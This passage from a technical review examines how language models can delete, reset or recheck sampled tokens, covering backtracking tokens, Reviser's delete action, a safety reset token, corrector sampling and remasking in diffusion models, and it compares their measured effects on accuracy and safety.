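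Ye and colleagues used the probe to decide when to delete a step. Whenever it detected regret, a program removed the latest step and the model sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems in one test set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. If each failure had come from a single rare draw, catching 60% of them would have cut the failure rate from 22% to about 9%. The much smaller gain suggests that the new draw was usually wrong too. In a simple model with one critical step per problem, the gain is consistent with a 93% chance of a wrong draw at that step. A perfect detector did considerably better, so the model could reach the right step if the program kept rejecting wrong ones.

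#### Learning from the errors themselves

Their second method put corrections into the pretraining data. At the start of each step, with a probability of up to 50%, they inserted a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a special token that means "go back". The step then started again, possibly with another inserted error. The model learns to retract a step by writing this token, and the rejected words stay in its context.

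This method worked far better than redrawing. On the same hardest problems, which needed 23 operations when the training problems needed at most 15, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% with a planting rate of 50%, and to 95% when the loss also masked the errors. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the model with the most planted errors trained on the fewest problems.

Masking therefore made little difference, and the models didn't learn to make many mistakes. With a planting rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, although a 15-step solution in the training data contained nearly four planted errors on average. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step was still the more likely choice, especially at low temperature. But at temperature 1 without truncation, a model that had learned the unmasked data perfectly would reproduce the planted errors at the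 rate they were planted, so masking should matter more when the sampler can draw from the whole distribution.

Building the regret probe took only a very small adjustment to a finished model, but correction was much harder to add later. When Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune a model pretrained only on error-free solutions, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Updating all the weights worked but took as much compute as pretraining on corrections. Tsui, by contrast, needed only a few thousand texts to teach a Llama model correction, and Cundy and Ermon also trained only added weights and the output layer. Their Llama models had already been trained on large amounts of human text, which presumably includes some corrections, while the models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had been pretrained without any.

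### Reviser: which improbable tokens does a model delete?

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) came closer to testing improbable tokens directly. It trained models with 100 million and 300 million parameters to write by moving a cursor. At each step, the model inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the cursor's left, or stops. The model's input is the list of its past actions, not the resulting text, so after it deletes a token, both the insertion and the deletion remain in its input.

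To teach deletion, Diab planted an error at each token of the training texts with a probability of 0.05. The writer types a wrong token, deletes it at once and types the right one. The wrong token comes from the same text, at most four positions away, and the loss masks it. Diab then took 400 partly written texts, added a token as if the model had just typed it, and calculated the probability that the model's next action would be to delete it:

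| Token just typed | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| The right token | 0.04 |
| A repeat of the token to its left | 0.85–0.87 |
| A token from nearby text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| A token sampled from GPT-2 | 0.05 |
| A token sampled from GPT-2 with probability below 0.01 | 0.07–0.09 |

GPT-2's samples include many good words, and 46% of the samples were more probable than the word in the original text, so their low overall deletion rate is not a failure. The last row is more informative because unlucky draws are usually plausible tokens with a probability below 0.01. The models deleted such tokens only about twice as often as correct ones.

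#### Two findings that seem to disagree

When the models wrote freely, improbability seemed to matter much more. Diab sampled continuations of 3,000 web passages at a temperature of 0.9 and measured the probability of each token under GPT-2. The median probability was 0.002 for tokens the models deleted and 0.085 for those they kept. Of the deleted tokens, 68% had a probability below 0.01, compared with 23% of the kept ones.

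Both findings can hold because the free texts show what share of the deleted tokens were improbable, while the planting test shows what share of improbable tokens the models delete. In the free texts, the models deleted about 3 tokens for every 100 they kept. About 2 of those 3 had a probability below 0.01, as did 23 of the 100 they kept. The models therefore deleted 2 of about 25 improbable tokens they generated, or 8%, which agrees with the 7–9% in the planting test. The same calculation for more probable tokens gives about 1%.

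The models were six or seven times as likely to delete an improbable token as a probable one, but they left over 90% of improbable tokens in place. Many of those were presumably harmless. The close agreement between the two rates may be partly luck. GPT-2 scores each token using only the words before it, while Reviser often fills gaps, so GPT-2 can assign a low probability to a token that fits the words already after it.

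In 68–71% of deletions, the replacement was more probable than the deleted token. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Diab points out, the deleted token was usually improbable to begin with, so any new draw was likely to be more probable. In the rainbow sentence, for example, almost any token the sampler drew after deleting *water* would be more probable than *water*.

A published example shows that the skill is narrow. A 100-million-parameter model generated *standards* twice in a row, deleted the second one and wrote *of*. In the same text, it left *accurate, accurate information* unchanged, where a comma separates the repeated words. In free writing, all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token the model had just generated, so it almost never went back to correct an error that became apparent later.

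#### How the planted errors determine what a model deletes

Diab also trained versions of the 100-million-parameter model with other kinds of planted errors. The table gives the probability of deletion just after three kinds of token.

| Wrong tokens in training | Random token | Repeated token | Right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nearby text | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Drawn by overall word frequency | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
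| Uniformly random, with a different writing order | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sampled from GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each version learned to delete the kind of error it had seen, except the one trained on GPT-2's samples, which learned to delete very little. A short calculation shows why. Let ε be the planting rate, q(x) the probability that a planted error at this point is token x, and p(x) the probability that an author would write x there. A model that had learned the examples perfectly would delete x with probability

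εq(x) / (εq(x) + (1 − ε)p(x))

Diab's main recipe takes the wrong token from eight nearby positions, so the left neighbour has about one chance in eight. If authors repeat a word at such a point once in a thousand times, the formula gives 0.87 for ε = 0.05, close to the measured rate. A wrong word that occurs nowhere nearby has q(x) = 0, and this ideal model would never delete it, however improbable it was. (The real models generalised a little beyond their examples.)

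Random planting does make deletion depend on improbability, but only extremely improbable tokens are likely to be deleted. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, q(x) is 0.00002 for every token. The ideal model would delete a token whose probability is 0.001, such as *water*, only 0.1% of the time. The deletion rate would reach one half only for tokens with a probability of about one in a million. The same limit applies to the random tokens that Cundy and Ermon planted, although their loss can teach the model further deletions from its own samples.

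Planting tokens sampled from a language model, which seems the natural way to imitate bad luck, produces useful examples only where that model's probabilities are wrong. If the model predicted authors perfectly, q(x) would equal p(x), the formula would give ε for every token, and there would be nothing to learn. With an imperfect model, the useful examples are tokens it draws more often than authors write them, which come from the overestimated tails that make sampling harmful. To learn from these examples, Reviser would have to recognise words whose probability GPT-2 overestimates. A model that could do this before the draw would give such words a lower probability, so deletion helps only if the model can recognise them better after they are drawn. The regret probe suggests that this is sometimes possible.

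Learning to delete had little effect on the finished texts. Adjacent repeated words were as common as in a version without deletion, and the share of repeated four-token sequences was 0.6 percentage points higher. Two of three language models used as judges preferred text from ordinary left-to-right models of the same size to Reviser's text. Masking the planted errors improved GPT-2's rating of the text, but the gain was only slightly larger than the difference that can occur between two identical training runs. Diab trained most versions only once. Much larger models might also learn more broadly what to delete.

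### Discarding the whole answer

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to produce a reset token when an answer has become harmful. The model then starts the whole answer again, so it doesn't need to find the bad token. The user sees only the new version, but the rejected text remains in the model's context, where it can help the model write something safer. The model can reset only once per answer.

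Training had two stages. In the first, the model read a request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. The harmful answer was cut at random points until a safety classifier labeled the beginning unsafe. The loss excluded this beginning.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one kind of pair, the better answer began harmfully, reset and ended safely, while the worse one stayed harmful to the end. In the other kind, the better answer was safe throughout, while the worse one abandoned a safe beginning for a harmful answer. This stage needed no masking because the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Each answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its beginning and the rest, and both answers in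 a pair begin the same way, so the beginning cancels out.

After the first stage of training, Llama used the reset token on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts, and after the second on 49.9%. That is far more often than necessary, since a version trained on the same data without the reset token gave an unsafe answer to only 5.2% of these prompts. The resets made users wait about a second longer for the first visible word. Making the token slightly less likely removed most of this delay and kept the model about as safe. In tests unrelated to safety, the models hardly ever reset.

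The results under random sampling are the most relevant to unlucky draws. The table shows the share of the 1,033 test prompts that received an unsafe answer. In the last column, a prompt counts as unsafe if at least one of ten sampled answers was unsafe.

| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample at T = 1 | Ten samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma without reset | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma with reset | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
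| Llama without reset | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama with reset | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

Moving from greedy decoding to one random sample added 14.4 points for Gemma without the reset token but only 1.5 with it. For Llama, the increases were 9.2 and 1.3 points. A single sample with the reset token was also safer than the better of two samples without it. These figures are good evidence that a model can learn to recover when random sampling makes an answer go wrong. They don't show how improbable the tokens that caused the problem were, because the classifier judged whole answers.

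The reset token responds to harmful content, not to surprising words. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may not transfer easily to invented facts or faulty reasoning, which are harder to identify than unsafe text, often easy to recognise after the fact. The word *water* in the rainbow sentence is one of these harder cases, and a classifier for harmful text would not flag it.

### How far to go back

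*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to take back a single reasoning step, which is longer than a token but shorter than a whole answer. It uses two small Llama models and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Half of the training recipe consists of complete correct solutions. The other half uses the beginning of a correct solution, followed by a step that can't lead to the target and a token that signals backtracking. The loss masks the wrong step, as in the first stage of the reset method.

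To solve a puzzle, the model samples N continuations. A program takes up to √N of those in which the model called for backtracking, removes the last step from each, and lets the model continue from the shorter solution. The program repeats this a set number of times and then picks the candidate with the lowest average surprisal. The paper reports a gain of over 40% compared with training on correct solutions alone. The gain comes partly from the search, which uses more computation on each puzzle, so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises a bad step.

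In these methods, the software uses improbability directly only in the final choice by surprisal. Like any threshold on surprisal, this choice penalizes correct tokens that are unusual and barely penalizes wrong tokens that the model gave a high probability.

Reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback, a safety method from 2026, trains a model to respond to a violation with a command that specifies how many tokens to remove. During training, a critic judges text that the model itself generates, and these judgements replace planted errors as the main source of examples. In the self-backtracking method, by contrast, the person who builds the training data decides which step is wrong, and the program always removes the latest step.

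The methods also differ in what the model can read after a deletion:

| Method | What it takes back | Rejected text still visible to the model | Errors in the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace token | The last token | No | Random tokens or digits, and the model's own samples |
| Corrected steps in pretraining | The start of a step | Yes | Quantities named too early |
| Reviser's delete action | The token left of the cursor | Yes, in the list of actions | Tokens from nearby text |
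| Reset token | The whole answer so far | Yes | Harmful answers |
| Self-backtracking | The last reasoning step | No | Steps that can't lead to the target |

If an improbable token was sampled by chance, removing it completely is enough. If the mistake was probable, the model is likely to repeat it after removal, and leaving the failed attempt visible can help it choose differently. Leaving it visible can also do harm. In *Contextual Drag*, models repeated errors from rejected drafts.

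All these delete commands target whatever training marked as wrong, such as repetition, a premature step or harmful content. A token's probability doesn't determine whether it is one of these errors. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might teach a model to target unlucky draws better, for the same reason that it can teach a model to write *Wait* after a slip. It would reinforce deleting draws that would otherwise lead to a wrong answer, but deleting a harmless word like *sunshine* would earn no extra reward.

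Diab applied reinforcement learning to Reviser, using a reward that favoured text to which a larger language model assigned high probability, with little repetition and enough length. After 200 training steps, Reviser still deleted a repeated token with a probability of about 0.86 and a token sampled from GPT-2 with a probability of about 0.05.

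## Rechecking tokens with later context: resampling and remasking

A model with a delete command has to learn when to use it, whereas other methods let the decoding program decide which tokens to replace. Once some of the following text exists, the program has the network recompute a token's probability and replaces the token if it no longer fits. Rechecking can reveal an error that had a high probability when it was sampled, but the later text can also make a bad token more probable.

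### What the following text adds

Write L for the text before a token x, and R for the text after it. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | L, R) ∝ p(x | L) × p(R | L, x)

The first factor is the probability the token had when the sampler drew it. The second is the probability of the following text given that token. The model that gives 90% to *Sydney* and 5% to *Canberra* as the capital of Australia favours the wrong city by odds of 18 to 1. The table shows how two continuations, with invented probabilities, change these odds.

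| Text that follows | Its probability after *Sydney* | Its probability after *Canberra* | Odds of *Sydney* to *Canberra* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 18 to 1 |
| *a planned city* | 0.01% | 2% | 1 to 11 |
| *home of the Opera House* | 2% | 0.01% | 3,600 to 1 |

The check finds a mistake that a surprisal threshold would have missed when the later context includes *a planned city*, but if that context mentions the Opera House instead, the mistake looks almost certain to be right.

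A model that writes from left to right will usually produce the second case, because each continuation depends on the city already in the text. After *Sydney*, the Opera House is 200 times as likely as the planned city. Later text can make an unlucky draw look probable in the same way. Suppose *droplets* has a 20% chance of following *water* in the rainbow sentence and a 0.01% chance of following *light*. Once the model has written *droplets*, the probability of *water* rises from 0.1% to about 67%. Later text is therefore better evidence when it doesn't depend on the doubtful token, for instance when the user's question determines what that text says.

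### Corrector sampling

An ordinary model can't directly compute the probability of a token given the next one. Computing it with Bayes' rule would require running the network once for every candidate token. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make this prediction in a single run.

Their training program occasionally moves a token to the right. For example, it might change *dispersion of light in* to *dispersion of in light*. After *of*, the model predicts *light* as usual. After *in*, it predicts *light* again, but now it can also use the following word. After *light*, it returns to predicting the next word. A small added embedding specifies which position to predict, since the network can't identify the swap from the words alone. In the main experiment, the program altered half of the training sequences, moving about 80 of the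 4,096 tokens in each. It moved them two places, so the model also learned to predict a token from the two that follow it.

To generate text, the sampler first draws two tokens in the ordinary way. The network then computes a new distribution for the first token given the second, and the sampler picks a replacement, which may be the same token. The sampler then picks the second token again, given the new first one. It can repeat this for several rounds, each requiring two more predictions.

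#### Why the error can fall

If every prediction were exact, random resampling would be a form of Gibbs sampling, which leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, so *water droplets* would be as common afterwards as before. Resampling can improve the text only if the prediction that uses the next token is more accurate than the original one, or if the program stops choosing at random.

Gat and colleagues analyse the first possibility. Let a be the error in predicting the first token of a pair, b the error in predicting the second from the first, and c the error in predicting the first from the second. Each error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For b and c, it is the largest such sum over all possible values of the known token. When errors are small, the total error for the pair is at most a + b under ordinary sampling. After many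 rounds of resampling, it is at most κ(c + b), where κ is at least 1 and is larger when the starting pair influences more of the later rounds.

They argue that a and b are about equal and that c is smaller, since the next token gives extra information. If a and b are 0.04 and c is 0.01, resampling has the lower bound only when κ is below 1.6. Even if c were zero, κ would have to be below 2. This condition is hard to meet because neighbouring tokens in real text often determine each other, as *Opera* and *House* do, which makes κ large. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens, resampling did better even when c had 75% as much noise as the ordinary predictions. But the simulation assigned random probabilities to all pairs, so neither token in a pair constrained the other much.

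#### What it achieved

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model the ordinary way on 900 billion tokens, then used the new method for the last 100 billion. For comparison, they trained a second copy the ordinary way throughout. When resampling, the program accepted the most probable candidate only if its probability was above 0.9.

The table shows four of the nine benchmarks, which test programming and grade-school maths. It also shows the mean of all nine, calculated from the published scores. All figures are percentages.

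| Benchmark | Ordinary training | New training, no resampling | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 25.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 35.2 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 36.3 |
| Java | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 37.9 |
| PHP | 28.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 |
| Mean of nine | 28.3 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 29.5 |

About 70% of the average gain after one round of resampling was present without any resampling, so most of the gain came from the training. A second round removed the part that resampling had added. Rechecking each token against the next two tokens instead of one gave similar scores but took more computation.

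Gat and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the actual next token of held-out text. On web text, one round raised the average from 66% to 70%. A model can score higher on this measure by concentrating its probability on its first choice, even where several words would fit, so part of the rise may come from taking the most probable candidate rather than from better predictions.

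The benchmark scores provide little evidence about unlucky tokens, because sampling at a temperature of 0.1 or less almost never produces them. Resampling also helped at higher temperatures in a further test on HumanEval+, but that test used a top-p of 0.95, which would still have excluded *water*. The check also uses very little later context. The token after *Sydney* is probably a comma, which fits either city, and the words *planned city* come too late for the check to use.

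### Masking a token again

Diffusion language models can recheck a token against much more text. They start from a row of masked positions, and on each pass the network predicts a probability distribution over possible tokens for each position. A decoding program fills the positions where the best candidate is probable enough, then runs the network again. The network reads in both directions, so each pass can also produce new probabilities for tokens already in place. LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2026, works through a text in blocks of 32 tokens and freezes each block before starting the next, so it can recheck a token only against that token's block and earlier ones.

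Filling several positions in one pass saves time, but the network's prediction for each one doesn't depend on the tokens chosen for the others. The chosen tokens may not fit together, even at temperature 0. LLaDA2.1 therefore has an editing rule that replaces a token when a different candidate has a probability above 0.5.

*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) gives an example where this rule fails. In the sentence *He felt very purple*, LLaDA2.1-mini gives *purple* a probability of about 0.00002, a surprisal of 10.8 nats. The rule still keeps *purple*, because it removes a token only when a replacement has a probability of at least 0.5, and here many words would fit. The most probable are *sad* at 0.12, *happy* at 0.11 and *excited* at 0.05. Yao's alternative, token-to-mask refinement, turns the suspect token back into a mask and lets a later pass fill it.

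Waiting can also prevent a bad edit. In one reading-comprehension problem, the correct answer was 857. The program had filled in the *8*, with a probability of 0.11, while the other two digits were still masked. At that point the network gave *6* a probability of 0.64, so the editing rule changed the answer to 657. With remasking, the program masked the *8* again and filled in the *5* and *7*, after which the network gave *8* a probability of 0.94.

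A mask is also better context for the other positions than a plausible mistake. Yao took the sentence *I went to [X] and visited the [mask] Tower* and varied X:

| X | Most probable word before *Tower* | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *France* | *Eiffel* | 0.97 |
| a mask | *Eiffel* | 0.82 |
| *banana* | *Eiffel* | 0.33 |
| *Japan* | *Tokyo* | 0.91 |

If a text is meant to be about France, sampling *Japan* is a mistake, and it leads the model to *Tokyo*. In the resulting sentence, *I went to Japan and visited the Tokyo Tower*, each word makes the other more probable, so neither will look improbable on the next pass. An absurd error such as *banana* is much easier to find. LLaDA2.1 learned to correct tokens from random errors like *banana*, but its own mistakes are more often like *Japan*.

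#### Three detectors and two limits

Yao tried three ways of deciding which tokens to mask again:

- LowProb masks a token whose probability, given the current context, is below a threshold, at first 0.3.
- T2T-Remask keeps LLaDA2.1's own trigger, a confident alternative, but masks the token instead of replacing it.
- LogitDiff masks a token whose probability has fallen by more than a set amount since the previous pass.

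Only LowProb would reliably catch *purple*, but it would also flag *sad*, whose probability of 0.12 is below the 0.3 threshold. LowProb uses only the token's probability, whereas excess surprisal would account for how spread out the distribution is. Without a limit on remasking, the program could mask *purple*, fill in *sad*, mask *sad*, fill in *happy* and never finish.

To limit remasking, the program in the first experiments could remask each position only once, and it could remask at most a quarter of the eligible positions in a block per pass. In a trial on 100 maths problems, very loose settings led to over 1,000 remaskings per answer, although answers averaged about 334 tokens. Accuracy was lower than with the best settings.

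The outcome depends on these rules as much as on the network. With the same network and probabilities, the editing rule keeps *purple* and LowProb removes it. The probabilities show which token is bad, but the decoding procedure determines whether it is removed.

#### Results that changed with the setup

*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) describes the same algorithm with the same examples, and reports the same 194 baseline errors on CMATH, a Chinese primary-school maths test. The two papers are therefore versions of one study, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

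The original headline result was an increase in CMATH accuracy from 82.33% to 88.25%. In 155 of the 194 baseline errors, the model reached the right number in its reasoning but garbled it in the final answer, for example by turning 18 into 188. Remasking reduced these garbled answers to 91, while reasoning errors fell only from 39 to 38.

A revision of *Remask, Don't Replace* reports later experiments that suggest this gain came from the test setup. With different decoding software and settings, the baseline on CMATH rose to 92.26%, and remasking added only 0.09 points. LLaDA2.1's developers had reported 94.99%, so the first baseline was almost 13 points too low, and remasking was probably repairing errors caused by the original setup. On HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems, the effect changed from a loss of 3 points (about five problems) to a gain of 3.66 points (about six).

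The results on GSM8K, a larger set of 1,319 maths problems, are more informative. LowProb flagged any token with a probability below 0.7, and the program could mask a position up to three times. Remasking corrected 56 wrong answers and made 35 right ones wrong, a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. Allowing only one remasking per position reduced the gain to 0.23 points, which suggests that the model refilled some positions while the tokens around them were still changing.

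Yao also compared three responses to the same flags. Replacing the flagged token immediately gave an accuracy of 89.39%, masking and refilling it within the same pass gave 89.99%, and leaving it masked until a later pass gave 91.13%. We would expect this order if later context helps, but neither difference between adjacent figures is statistically significant.

Most flags were false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9, only 1.2% of remasked positions received a different token. Because the network usually restores the same token, false alarms do less harm here than in Theron's experiments, where inserted doubt often spoiled a sound solution. But they still take time, and across 17 benchmarks remasking needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes as the editing rule.

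How well the method works also depends on how the network was trained. A masked diffusion model normally learns to predict only masked positions, so its predictions at filled positions may be unreliable. LLaDA2.1 was also trained to correct wrong tokens. On LLaDA-8B-Base, which had no such training, LowProb raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.08 points.

#### Errors made by filling several positions at once

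A rule related to LogitDiff did help an earlier LLaDA model. *Saber* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) remasks the tokens whose probability has fallen most since the previous pass. Its code remasks at least one token on every pass, even if none is wrong. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the model solved 45.1% with remasking and 35.2% without.

Much of this gain comes from repairing errors that the program itself causes by filling many positions at once. With 256 passes, ordinary decoding, which fills one position per pass, solved 43.3% of the problems, and a version of Saber solved 44.5%, or about two more problems. A left-to-right model fills one position at a time, so it doesn't make these errors. Yao's main tests also ran at temperature 0, so the bad tokens there did not come from random draws.

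### Prevention compared with repair

Truncation rules such as top-p and min-p keep improbable tokens out from the start, with almost no extra computation, but they also reduce variety. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that a top-p of 0.9 excludes 8% of the tokens human writers choose, which would be about 40 in a 500-token text.

Rechecking could in principle be more selective than top-p, because it can keep an unusual word that the following text supports. In the rainbow sentence, for example, top-p would exclude *a*, but a recheck should keep it once *beam of light* follows.

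The methods tested so far lose some of this advantage. Where many tokens would fit, LowProb flags whichever one was chosen, and greedy refilling then favours the most common option. Random resampling with accurate probabilities would preserve variety, but it would leave improbable tokens as common as they were. Removing more of them requires a rule that prefers likely text, which will also remove some good words.

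The two approaches miss different errors:

| Token and what follows | Top-p of 0.9 before the draw | Recheck with later context |
|---|---|---|
| *water*, then an account of how light bends | Excludes it | Can flag it |
| *water*, then *droplets* | Excludes it | May accept it |
| *sunshine*, which is harmless | Excludes it | May flag it |
| *Sydney*, then *a planned city* | Keeps it | Can flag it |
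| *Sydney*, then *home of the Opera House* | Keeps it | Accepts it |

When the model puts 90% of the probability on *Sydney*, truncating with a top-p of 0.9 removes *Canberra* and makes a likely mistake certain. Rechecking might catch the mistake, but only if the text later mentions something that doesn't fit Sydney. If the whole passage is consistent with the error, the model will still give *Sydney* a high probability on rechecking, and only an outside source or a differently worded question could reveal the mistake.

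A decoder could use truncation to exclude the most improbable tokens and rechecking to correct mistakes that were probable when sampled. But La Rosa found no reliable gain in accuracy from truncation at ordinary temperatures, so removing the same improbable tokens afterwards is unlikely to help much either. Any larger benefit from rechecking would have to come from correcting probable errors like *Sydney*.
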